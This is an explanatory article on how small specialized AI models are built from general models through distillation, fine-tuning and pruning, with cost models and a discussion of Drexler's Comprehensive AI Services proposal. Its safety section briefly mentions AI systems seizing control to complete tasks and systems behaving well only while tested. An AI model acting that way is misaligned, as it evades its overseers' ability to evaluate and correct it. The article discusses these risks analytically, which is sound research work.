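# Dependence of Specialized Small Models on General Frontier Models

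## Specialized models, general models and what dependence means

Many AI systems that do a single job, such as sorting support tickets or identifying what a bank customer wants, are small models that developers built with the help of a much larger, general model. Some are modified copies of a general model, others were trained on text that a general model wrote, and many fit both descriptions. Whether specialized AI needs general AI matters to the companies that sell either kind. It also matters to people in AI safety who think the world should rely on many narrow systems and not build very capable general ones.

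Suppose a company receives thousands of support tickets a week and wants to route each one to the right team. Sending every ticket to a large language model, along with a list of the teams, is slow, and the company pays for each ticket. Instead, its engineers run the large model once over twenty thousand old tickets and train a small model to predict the labels it gives them. The small model then routes new tickets without the large one.

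The large model in this example is a *general model*, meaning a model trained on broad data that performs many unrelated tasks. Economists and computer scientists often call it a foundation model. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain that developers pay for the expensive first stage of training because they can then adapt the result cheaply to a wide range of uses. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models at a given date. The small ticket sorter is a *specialist*, a model built and deployed for one task or a narrow family of tasks. The large model's labels were used to train the ticket sorter, so the large model is the *teacher* and the ticket sorter is the *student*. The labels are *synthetic data*, meaning training examples that a model wrote, labelled or filtered.

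*Distillation* means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities, answers, reasoning or judgments. In the older, stricter sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the possible answers, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between the two models' distributions. Training the student to copy only the teacher's final labels is distillation in a looser sense.

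The small model is usually built from an earlier model too. *Training from scratch* means starting from random weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), with no earlier model and no teacher. Engineers seldom do this with text. Instead, they take an already trained network, the *base model*, and train it further on examples of the task, which is called *fine-tuning*. To make a classifier, they add a new output layer with random weights to the base model and then train both together, as *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (2025) describes. Fine-tuning takes little computation because there are few labelled examples compared with the text used to train the base model, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). A third method, *pruning*, removes parts of a trained network and retrains what is left.

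In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025), a large model proposes labels for texts, and a small model trained on those proposals gives the final answer. The test sets include customers' questions to a bank. Developers use small models this way mostly to save money and time. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026), developers replaced a large model on one subtask with a student of 8 billion parameters. The teacher had cost about $1.90 to $7.70 per thousand decisions, and the student cost $0.19 to $0.38, making it about 5 to 40 times cheaper. The student's figure assumes a processor that is always busy, so a firm with few requests would save less. Response times differ even more. In the tests of *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), a large model took a median of 981 milliseconds to recognize what a user wanted, while fine-tuned classifiers took a few milliseconds at most.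 The classifiers were also 11.8 percentage points more accurate on a set of airline-travel queries, though the two approaches tied on a broader set of 150 kinds of request.

These are the costs of running a specialist, though, and they leave open what it took to make one.

### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the question important in AI safety. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. It proposes an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a bounded job, such as translating a document or proposing a design for a spacecraft. In this view, general capability belongs to the whole collection of services, including those that develop new services,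 rather than to any single service.

Drexler offered a spatial picture of how that could work. Each point in the space is a task, and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor, and broader services are larger tiles. A gap is a place where nobody has built a service yet. When a request lands in a gap, a slower and more expensive service can fill it by training new models on demand. Automated research systems, which are slower and more expensive still, back up that service. With enough services and a good way of matching requests to them, the whole collection does what a general agent could do.

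In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson summarized the safety case for specialized systems. If many services, often from separate firms, do the work, each has a task too narrow for there to be much risk of it seizing control of the world to complete that task. Drexler's own reasons were closer to ordinary engineering. Developers can test a component by itself without wondering whether a system with its own aims is behaving well for the test. They can also have independent systems criticize one another's proposals and limit what information each component holds. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) add that a narrow model may lack dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons, and may be easier to take apart and verify. They also point out that acting autonomously in the world requires a broad range of skills,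 which a collection of narrow tools would keep separate.

These are arguments about how such systems ought to behave, and nobody has tested them at the scale Drexler had in mind. He also warned that the same services could help people build dangerous agents, and he thought someone would probably build such agents unless others actively prevented it.

Drexler's proposal allowed for general capability, though it is often remembered as stricter. He wrote that the "C" in CAIS is in effect the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence), and he was happy for a translation service to draw on enormous knowledge of history and chemistry so long as it only translated. He wanted to avoid packing everything into one agent. A stricter plan is to never build the general model and instead cover the economy's tasks with a *portfolio of specialists*, a collection meant to do together what a general model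 could do.

Where the specialists come from matters a great deal for the stricter plan, but this was easy to overlook in 2019. As Matthew Barnett notes in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Drexler's report appeared only months after fine-tuning had caught on for language models and shortly before OpenAI released GPT-2, which showed how many tasks a single text predictor could attempt. Barnett's impression from the report had been that each task would have a separate model trained from scratch. Drexler revisited the scheme in 2023 in light of language models.

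But the 2019 text already allowed for a general model upstream. Drexler's list of ways to constrain AI systems includes distillation, which requires a teacher model, as a way to limit how much information a model contains. One chapter considers a near-worst case in which developers use an opaque general system they do not trust to produce compact learning systems. They select strongly for small size so that these systems retain as little of the original's knowledge and purposes as possible. Drexler's version is therefore compatible with a general teacher, which the stricter plan rules out.

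### Weights, outputs and judgments

A specialist can depend on a general model through three channels, and developers would have to replace each of them in a different way.

The most literal form of dependence is on *weights*, since a fine-tuned specialist is its base model with the weights adjusted. According to Michaud and colleagues, developers typically make domain-specific models this way today, with some notable exceptions. A developer who has a copy of the base model can keep using it whatever happens to the company that trained it. A developer who starts without a base model has to use task data to teach the specialist everything about language that a base model would already have learned.

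In the *outputs* channel, the student learns from what the teacher wrote, as in the ticket story. *TickIt* (2025), a system that decides which support tickets need escalation, works this way in daily use. When a support analyst upvotes the language model's output, that output becomes the training label for the ticket. Once enough labels accumulate, the developers fine-tune on them and update the live model. A student can depend on a teacher's labels even if some of them are wrong. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, the teacher agreed with itself only 72.7% of the time, so the developers treated it as a noisy annotator. The paper cites earlier work in which students ended up better than their teachers.

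Dependence through *judgments* is harder to spot. The general model filters the training examples, grades the student's answers, or assigns the reward used in training, but it need not write anything for the student to imitate. A specialist trained only on sentences that people wrote could still depend heavily on the general model that selected them. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts customers' messages into roughly 250 intents while a language model checks its predictions. In one variant, the checker emits a single token, and the probability of that token determines whether the prediction is accepted or sent to a human.

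Outputs and judgments are hard to separate in classifiers, because a label is both a piece of text and a verdict. The distinction is clearer for a model that drafts replies to customers. Writing the sample replies and marking the student's attempts are separate jobs, and a developer might buy one from a general model and pay people for the other. *TickIt* already combines the two sources, with the machine supplying the outputs and analysts supplying the judgments. People can do either job, but it can be laborious. The customer-intent project began with experts assigning the labels by hand, and its developers turned to language models for that reason.

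### One-time or continuing, general or frontier

A specialist has a *one-time dependence* on a general model if the general model is needed to make it but not afterwards. For example, once the ticket classifier is finished, it would keep working even if the company behind the teacher closed down.

Suppose the company that owns the classifier launches a new product, and customers report faults that no old ticket mentions. The classifier now needs new labeled examples. If the engineers use a general model to label them every time this happens, they have a *continuing dependence*, in which the specialist needs new general models, or repeated access to one, to stay useful. In most cases, how quickly the task changes probably determines whether the dependence continues. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that, where the categories were fixed, fine-tuned classifiers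 were at least as accurate as prompted large models, at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost. It recommends large models where the categories shift rapidly. A specialist in a field that changes that fast will need frequent retraining, and a person or a model will have to supply new labels each time.

Continuing dependence can mean needing repeated access to an old model, which requires only that someone kept the file and can afford to run it, or needing ever newer models, which requires an industry that keeps producing them.

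The claim that specialized models need frontier models is much stronger than the claim that they need general models. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), the best classifier tested was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact language model from 2019. DistilBERT is general in that it learned from broad text and can be adapted to many unrelated tasks, but it is nowhere near the frontier and wasn't when it came out. A specialist that writes software or plans experiments may well need a far stronger teacher than one that sorts tickets.

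Together, the two distinctions determine how serious a problem dependence is for the stricter plan. If specialists need only a modest general model, and only once, the existing models are enough and developers could stop making new ones now. If specialists need a frontier teacher once, somebody has to build it and accept whatever risks come with it, but could in principle switch it off afterwards. If specialists need frontier models repeatedly, the plan permanently relies on the models it was meant to avoid.

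### When specialists would count as parasitic

Put bluntly, the objection is that specialists are parasitic on general models. This is true only if developers could not make specialists, or could not keep them competitive, without the general models. Descent from a general model is not enough to show this. Nearly every specialist could have a general ancestor simply because fine-tuning is convenient, just as most new houses contain machine-cut timber although people can build without it.

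The ticket tests show that a specialized model can be built from a pretrained model and barely need it. Fine-tuned DistilBERT classified 87.7% of 9,567 test tickets correctly. A linear classifier using weighted word counts, a decades-old technique with no base model, got 86.3%, or about 134 fewer tickets. Both classifiers learned from the same labels, so the comparison tests dependence through the weights channel alone, and it covers only one easy task with eight categories. (The best prompted large model got 47.7%, but some of the prompted models' answers were cut off before they reached a label, so that score is weak evidence of what general models can do.) For this company, the word "parasitic" would be false, or at most apply to the 1.4 points of accuracy that the pretrained weights added.

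"Competitive" also needs a point of comparison. A specialist can fall behind a rival specialist that has a better teacher, or behind the general model itself once that becomes cheap enough to use directly. The second possibility worried early readers of Drexler. Rohin Shah, one of the critics Hanson quoted, expected that a single general agent, once anyone could build one, would outperform a collection of services at most tasks. "Could not make" also frequently means "could not make at a price anyone would pay", as with the 250 intents that experts once labelled by hand. A government that wanted to do without general models might pay that price, but a start-up would not.

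The charge of dependence can hold for a portfolio of specialized models even if it fails for many of them. Sorting tickets is a small, well-understood part of the range of tasks Drexler describes, with plenty of examples and stable categories. The stricter plan must also cover difficult tasks and fill gaps as new tasks appear, which in Drexler's account is work for the broadest and most expensive services. If the tasks that matter most to the economy turned out to need a general model as a teacher, the plan would fail even with a hundred independent specialists for easy tasks.

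## How skill passes from a general model to a small one

What a developer can take from a general model depends on how much of it they can see. A developer who has the weights can cut the network down and keep the useful parts. If they can see only the probabilities behind each answer, they can train a small model to reproduce them. A customer who sees only text can still do a good deal by training a small model on that text.

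### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its modern form. A classifier produces a raw score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The three Google researchers first divided every score z by a number T, which they called the temperature:

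pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the teacher in the ticket example gives one ticket a score of 4 for "billing", 2 for "account access" and 0 for "hardware". At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. "Billing" is still the most likely category, but the other two probabilities are now large enough to influence training. A plain label would identify the ticket only as billing, while the student can also learn from the flatter distribution that the ticket reads a little like an access problem and hardly at all like a hardware fault. Hinton and his co-authors used the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good classifier has a very small chance of mistaking for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of mistaking for a carrot.

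The student trains on a weighted sum of two losses, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes in this form:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(label, student) + α · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both softened at temperature T. α sets the balance between the two terms. A high temperature shrinks the training signal from the soft probabilities by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² restores it. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

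One student might give the billing ticket scores of 4, 2 and 0, exactly like the teacher, while another gives it 4, 0 and 2. Both assign 0.87 to "billing", so their cross-entropy with the label is the same, 0.14. The divergence from the teacher is zero for the first student. For the second, it is 0.20 at T = 1, or 0.62 at T = 2 after multiplying by T². The second student has swapped the scores for hardware and account access, an error that can be detected only by comparing its probabilities with the teacher's.

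In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities at T = 20. In another test, the smaller network's training examples included no 3s. After a single number in the trained network was corrected, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for other digits. In speech recognition, a model trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with a teacher model's probabilities, compared with 58.9% for a model trained on all the data.

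These teachers were both specialized models, one for reading digits and the other for recognizing speech. Distillation needs a teacher that has learned something the student hasn't, and a general model is a convenient choice because it can already attempt most tasks a developer might have in mind.

Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at every position. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this requires the teacher's score for every token in its vocabulary, and that the student must use the same vocabulary. A developer could in principle get these scores without having the teacher's weights, but the simplest way to get so many is to run the teacher on their own machines.

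### Training on what the teacher writes

With access to text alone, a developer can treat the teacher's answers as if people had written them. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out this method for machine translation. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible translation of a sentence, but the number of possible translations grows exponentially with length. They kept a single translation, the highest-scoring one that a search procedure could find. The recipe was to train a teacher, have it translate every sentence in the training set, and train the student on the results. If x is the original sentence and ŷ is the teacher's translation, the student minimizes:

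loss = −log p(ŷ | x)

Training a student on only the teacher's chosen translation discards much of the teacher's information. In Kim and Rush's tests on German and English, that translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. Developers today often sample answers at random instead of searching for the top-scoring one. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, the sampled text is then an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. A provider that hides its model's probabilities but sells its text therefore still reveals them in a noisier form.

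Final answers are less useful for training when a task takes many steps, because they show little of how the teacher reached them. Developers then train the student on the *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes out before it answers, using the same loss on a longer text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of the same name, describes fine-tuning six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, for two to three passes over 800,000 samples. Four of these students started from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models, so each got its initial weights from one general model and its training data from another. This method also needs only text, but the text must include the full trace, which a provider can withhold while still selling the answers.

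### Scoring what the student writes

A student model trained only on its teacher's text has no examples of how to continue after its own mistakes. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake leaves the student continuing from text unlike its training examples, which makes another mistake more likely. Song and Zheng note that, in the worst case, the total error can grow with the square of the answer's length.

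*On-policy distillation* deals with this by having the student write and the teacher score. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed an early version for language models. In the version that Thinking Machines describes, the student first writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher then reads the answer and returns the probability that it would have given to each token. Training makes the student less likely to repeat tokens that it rated more highly than the teacher did, and more likely to repeat tokens that it underrated. The procedure minimizes the *reverse* KL divergence, averaged over text that the student wrote:

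KL(student ‖ teacher) = average of [log p(token | student) − log p(token | teacher)]

If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5, the bracket is about 3.9 when the teacher assigns it 0.01 and about 0.2 when the teacher assigns it 0.4.

In one of the company's examples, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher penalized the tokens that began this line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens. Marking the answer right or wrong would not have shown where the reasoning failed.

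The order of the two models in the formula matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. The forward divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), penalizes a student for giving low probability to text that is likely under the teacher. A small student may respond by spreading its probability thinly, and then generate text that the teacher would almost never produce. The reverse divergence penalizes such text, which pushes the student towards a narrower set of good answers. Agarwal and colleagues tried both on text from the student and found that the better choice depended on the task.

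On-policy distillation needs token probabilities from the teacher, but not many. The simplest version uses one per position, for the token the student chose, and the teacher can score a whole answer in a single pass. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes a fuller version that compares the two models on the student's 16 most likely tokens. However, the developer normally needs access to the teacher throughout training, whereas a file of written answers can be reused for years.

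The method also assumes that the student can already write passably. Agarwal and colleagues state this assumption, and their students had all been trained beforehand. A student almost never generates a token to which it assigns a probability near zero, so the teacher can rarely give that token a high score. Developers therefore tend to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first and use on-policy scoring afterwards.

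A stronger teacher is not always a better one. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics, a teacher becomes worse at continuing a student's solution correctly as the student's part gets longer. They also describe a study of distillation during pretraining in which improving the teacher helped a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, then made the student worse.

Some recent methods don't need a larger teacher. In self-distillation, a developer gives a model a hint or a worked solution and uses its predictions to train the same model without that help. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) also describes a method, now common among frontier developers, in which specialized models teach a general model instead of learning from one. Developers train copies of the same general base model separately for mathematics, code and other fields, then distill them into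 a single general model.

### Cutting the general model down

Pruning requires the most access to the general model because the developer has to edit its weights. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, reduced a model of 15 billion parameters to versions with about 8 and 4 billion. They ran 1,024 text samples through the network, ranked its components by how strongly they responded, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. Deletion damages the model, so they retrained what was left with the original as teacher. The training loss was again a divergence between the two models' probabilities.

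The weights that survive pruning retain much of what the original model learned. After the same short retraining on 1.8 billion tokens, the best pruned network had a prediction loss of 2.05, compared with 3.95 for a network of the same size that started from random weights (lower is better). NVIDIA's finished 8-billion-parameter model needed 94 billion training tokens, about a fortieth of the 3.8 trillion used for the company's earlier model of that size. It scored 63.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 54.7 for the earlier model and 66.6 for the original. However, when the original's training is included, the computation for all three sizes fell only 1.8-fold.

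*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the recipe to a Polish-language model. During retraining, the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities for the next word, not from the word that actually came next in the text, because earlier pruning work had found that the probabilities were enough. In either case, pruning produces a smaller general model, which still needs fine-tuning on a task to become a specialist.

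### Replacing a general model inside an agent

Companies rarely start with a list of tasks and a wish for specialists. More often they have a working product that sends everything to one large model. If the product is an *agent*, meaning software in which a language model chooses actions and calls other programs, a single request may involve dozens of such calls, many of them repetitive. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, set out a procedure for moving those calls to small models. It has six steps:

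1. Log the agent's calls to the general model, apart from its direct conversation with users. Record the prompts, the responses and the contents of any calls to other programs.
2. Clean the logs by removing personal and confidential information. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough.
3. Cluster the prompts to find recurring tasks, such as extracting data or summarizing one type of document.
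4. Choose a small model for each task, considering its abilities, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each small model on the examples for its task.
6. Retrain the small models, and the router that directs requests to them, as usage changes. This means going back to step 2 or step 4.

The paper mentions distillation only as an option in step 5, but the process relies on the general model well before then. The general model wrote every response in the logs, so a small model trained on them is already learning from its outputs. The small models in step 4 are pretrained on broad text, and the paper's suggested candidates include the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. In a demonstration, NVIDIA used the large model's logged behaviour both to train the small models and to test them.

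A general model can help even before any logs are collected. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* describes a team that settled on the behaviour it wanted by rewriting prompts for a frontier model, because a new prompt takes minutes to try and a new round of fine-tuning takes days or weeks. The team then replayed prompts from more than 500 recorded production batches to collect 11,600 training examples. There was good reason to fine-tune, since five off-the-shelf small models fell short of the larger ones' quality, and the untuned version of the student eventually deployed produced malformed calls in 23% of cases.

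A small model can completely replace the general model on a single stable task, as with the ticket sorter, but Belcak and colleagues don't expect this for a whole agent. They examined three open-source agents and estimated that specialists could reliably take over about 60%, 40% and 70% of the calls. They based these estimates on reading how the agents work, and nobody made the replacements to check them. The remaining calls, such as those for planning a software architecture or recovering from an unexpected error, would stay with the large model at least initially. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a similar design in which a router tries a small model first and sends the request to a large one if the small model is uncertain or keeps failing automatic checks.

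Step 6, retraining, is harder to judge. NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for this kind of work, says retraining is necessary because company documents, users' habits and connected programs keep changing. But once a specialist has taken over a task, the new logs contain its own answers. Training on those answers unfiltered would mostly reinforce its existing behavior, including its mistakes. The developer needs better answers from people, a record of which jobs succeeded, or new answers from the general model. The procedure permits all three, so it does not by itself make the developer keep depending on the general model, although going back to that model probably takes the least effort.

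Specialized models depended on general ones before language-model agents existed. Hinton and his co-authors also built 61 specialists for an image collection with 15,000 labels, each focused on 300 easily confused labels, and they needed a generalist network at every stage. They started each specialist from the generalist's weights and used the generalist's predictions to decide which labels belonged together. When a new image arrived, the generalist's top prediction determined which specialists to run. Adding the specialists raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%, and training them took days, compared with months for the generalist.

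### A compute account

A hypothetical but realistic case shows that the developer of a specialist model pays for little of the computation behind it. Suppose a student model with 3 billion parameters is trained once on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in total. A teacher model with 200 billion active parameters (those used for any given token) generated all the examples.

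Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOPs per active parameter. Training on a token takes roughly six, because it involves calculating how to adjust each weight as well as making a prediction. In the table, the student's base model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the teacher's training compute is an assumed round number.

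| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 6 × 3 billion × 50 million | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Writing the examples | 2 × 200 billion × 50 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Pretraining the student's base | 6 × 3 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Training the teacher | assumed | 10²⁵ |

Writing the examples takes about 22 times as much computation as training the student on them. Pretraining the base model takes about 200,000 times as much as fine-tuning it. The teacher would have to write training sets for half a million specialists like this one to use as much computation as its own training did. These figures leave out failed attempts, the prompts the teacher has to read, and running the student after deployment.

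Thinking Machines published figures for a real case, in which an 8-billion-parameter student learned mathematics from 400,000 prompts with answers by a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher used 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the student used 3.8 × 10²⁰, a ratio of about 2.2. This ratio is much smaller than in the invented case, mainly because the teacher was only four times the student's size. The simple formulas would have given a ratio of 1.3, so they are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

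The developer of the hypothetical specialist pays the full cost of fine-tuning by renting processors. The developer also pays the teacher's provider for the answers the teacher writes, which would cost $500 at an assumed $10 per million tokens. Part of that $500 may go towards recovering the cost of training the teacher. The developer avoids this charge if someone has already published a suitable set of answers, and pays nothing for the base model's pretraining if the model is free to download. In Thinking Machines' own comparison of methods, on-policy distillation was about 9 times cheaper than training on written answers when those answers already existed, and about 30 times cheaper when the teacher still had to write them.

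The specialist's price therefore reflects, at most, the two smallest rows of the table and a small fraction of the largest. A developer who also had to pretrain the base would need more than 8,000 times as much computation, even without replacing the teacher, though a single narrow task might not need such a broad base.

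## Why one shared general model is cheaper than many separate ones

The developer of the hypothetical specialist model pays little because thousands of other developers use the same base model and teacher. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that Drexler's original report had overlooked this kind of sharing, which he said changes how quickly automation would spread and who would supply it.

As Barnett read Drexler's report, developers would train each separate model with the least computation that would do the job. Automation would start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, spread through the economy, and eventually speed up AI research itself. Barnett acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this. Separate training might have made sense in 2018, when training budgets were tiny, but Barnett thought it made no sense if adequate performance takes 10²⁵ FLOP, because each developer would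 have to pay for that much computation again.

### The cost model

In Barnett's illustration, which uses invented prices, automating any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving cars, costs $1 trillion with a separate model. Alternatively, a developer could spend $999 billion on a general model and then adapt it for $1 billion per task.

Let N be the number of tasks and c the cost of training a separate model for one of them. Let F be the fixed cost of the general model and a the cost of adapting it to one task. Then:

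separate models = N × c

shared model = F + N × a

break-even at N = F / (c − a)

With Barnett's numbers the break-even point is 999 / (1,000 − 1), or exactly one task.

| Tasks | Separate models | Shared general model | Shared cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $101 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | $11 billion |
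| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion | $2 billion |

The general model pays for itself so quickly because Barnett's prices make c equal to F + a. In effect, he assumed that automating a single task requires everything that goes into a general model. If a separate model cost $50 billion, sharing would save money only from the 21st task onward. At $2 billion, sharing would break even at 999 tasks, and if c were no higher than a, the general model would never pay for itself.

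Real tasks also differ in difficulty. In an economy with 1,000 tasks, 900 might cost $500 million each to automate separately, while the other 100 cost $50 billion each. Adapting the general model costs $1 billion per task, as before. Automating every task separately would cost $5.45 trillion, while building the general model and adapting it to every task would cost about $2 trillion. The cheapest plan, at about $1.55 trillion including the general model, is to adapt it to the 100 hard tasks and train models for the 900 easy ones from scratch. Nine out of ten specialized models would then be built without the general model, but somebody would still build it because it saves $49 billion on each hard task.

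### Once somebody has paid for the general model

A developer who can download a base model for free can ignore F, so training from scratch is cheaper only when c is less than a. Ticket sorting may be such a case, since a classifier based on word counts costs very little to train. But c and a have to be the costs of reaching the same quality, and this classifier is slightly less accurate, so the example holds only for a company that can accept the lower accuracy.

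If the supplier recovers F by charging customers equally across 100 tasks, the fee per task would be $9.99 billion, and the price of an adapted model would rise to $10.99 billion. A developer who could build a separate model for $5 billion would then do so, even though adapting the existing one would use only $1 billion of resources. Each customer who left would also raise the fee for those who remained.

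The fixed cost may also recur with each new generation of general models. If there are five generations, developers readapt every specialist each time, and separately trained models last throughout, the break-even point becomes 5F / (c − 5a). That is still only about five tasks at Barnett's prices, but if separate models cost $50 billion each, the break-even point rises from 21 tasks to 111. If each general model also cost three times as much as the one before, the five would cost a total of about $121 trillion, and Barnett's trillion-dollar separate models would be cheaper at 100 tasks.

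That comparison favours separate models because it leaves out the cost of retraining them when they too go out of date. If developers had to retrain them just as often, and F stayed the same, the break-even point would return to where it started. A developer who depends on the general model only once can ignore later generations. Paying F repeatedly is a problem mainly when the task keeps changing or when a rival with a newer model would take the customers.

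### How large the real costs are

The algebra doesn't give real values for F, a and c, but the compute figures for the invented 3-billion-parameter student give a rough idea of how much the answer can vary. F, the compute for training the teacher and pretraining the student's base model, is about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute for writing the examples and fine-tuning on them, a, is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. F is therefore about half a million times a, compared with about a thousand times in Barnett's illustration.

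If a developer working alone had to pretrain an equally broad base, c would be about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and sharing would use less total compute from the 57th specialist onward. If a base needing a hundredth of that compute were enough for one narrow task, sharing would use less only after about 5,700 specialists. Both thresholds rest on assumed inputs and are not real-world estimates, but the break-even point clearly depends heavily on c.

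The cost c is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Developers know a because they pay it, and the companies that train general models know roughly what a training run costs. To learn c, someone would have to train a specialist from scratch to the same standard, and few people have a reason to do that when a suitable base model is free. Experiments are needed to determine whether skills build on one another, so that a narrow model needs broad training to perform well. If they do, c is close to F + a, and the relative sizes of Barnett's prices are about right.

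The model also leaves out options between the two extremes. For example, two translation services could share a base trained only for translation, which would save money without requiring a model that also writes code.

### Sudden automation, few suppliers and common ancestors

Barnett concluded that automation would arrive all at once. Suppose the economy can spend $1 trillion a year on automation at his prices. Developers building separate models would automate one task each year, while developers building a general model would automate one in the first year and a thousand in the second.

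Barnett called this the opposite of what Hanson had predicted. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson held that innovation rarely comes in big lumps, and distinguished this from Drexler's claim that AI's *tasks* need not be lumpy either. A task is lumpy in this sense if splitting it into separate services would be much less efficient. One critic Hanson quoted already expected services that need similar faculties to be more efficient as a single entity. Barnett's claim is milder than the critic's, because developers can share the cost of training and still deploy separate services.

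The shift to general models may be more gradual than Barnett's prices suggest. He noted that generality comes in degrees: GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3. He guessed that it would take 5 to 10 orders of magnitude more training compute to get from a model barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks to one that could automate almost everything people do. If compute grew tenfold every two years, that would take 10 to 20 years. One commenter on his essay objected that AI systems would soon help find better algorithms, which would shorten the transition. Barnett agreed that this could speed up progress, but he still didn't expect a small increase in compute to cause a sudden jump in generality.

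He also thought that only a few firms would supply general models, because a leading model costs a great deal to train and a firm two orders of magnitude behind the leader would have effectively no market share. The cost model supports only part of this. At Barnett's prices, an economy with 100 tasks could pay for 99 rival general models and still spend less than it would on separate specialists. The fixed cost F limits the number of suppliers only if so many customers choose the best model that its rivals can't earn enough to cover F. That seems likely for the hardest tasks, but much less likely for sorting tickets, where a compact model from 2019 was good enough to win.

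Hanson gave other reasons why technology firms grow large, including patent pools and the fixed cost of complying with regulation. On his account, the number of suppliers depends on law as well as on the price of a training run. One commenter remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole system of services fitting on one floor of DeepMind's building. Barnett accepted that the 2019 scheme was compatible with concentrated development, but thought that general models made concentration nearly certain. According to an automated summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler's recent work leaves the future of economic concentration underexplored.

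If a few firms supply the base models, most important specialized models will be modified copies of them. Barnett pointed out that a fault in a base model could then turn up in services throughout the economy, though he thought centralized development would also be easier to control, which might roughly offset that risk. Another commenter doubted the premise, arguing that GPT was broad but shallow and that many fields would still need independently built tools.

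### Why anyone builds a specialist at all

Barnett argues that even when training costs are shared, a company would make a specialist rather than send every request to the general model, because general models cost more to run. After fine-tuning, a developer will want to compress the model as far as the task allows. He expected translation to need far less computation than the work of a chief executive, and that work might benefit from a model more general than any person.

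If a specialist costs a to make, and each request costs g with the general model and s with the specialist, the developer recovers the cost of making it after a / (g − s) requests. At the prices in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, the student model saved between $1.52 and $7.51 per thousand decisions. If such a student cost $10,000 to make, the developer would recover the money after 1.3 to 6.6 million decisions. A company with 5,000 tickets a week would have to wait 5 to 25 years, so it should either find a much cheaper way to make the specialist or keep using the general model.

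Specialized models therefore depend on somebody having paid to train general models and on those general models remaining expensive to run. If general models became cheap enough to run, many specialized models would no longer be worth using, however little they cost to make, though speed would still justify some of them.

### Drexler's revision

When Drexler reviewed his own report in 2023, he conceded that he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas language models showed that a single general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued against general agents on the grounds that their designers would have to pack many different functions into one system. He wrote that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, and he now thought that general agents might be easier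 to build than he had believed.

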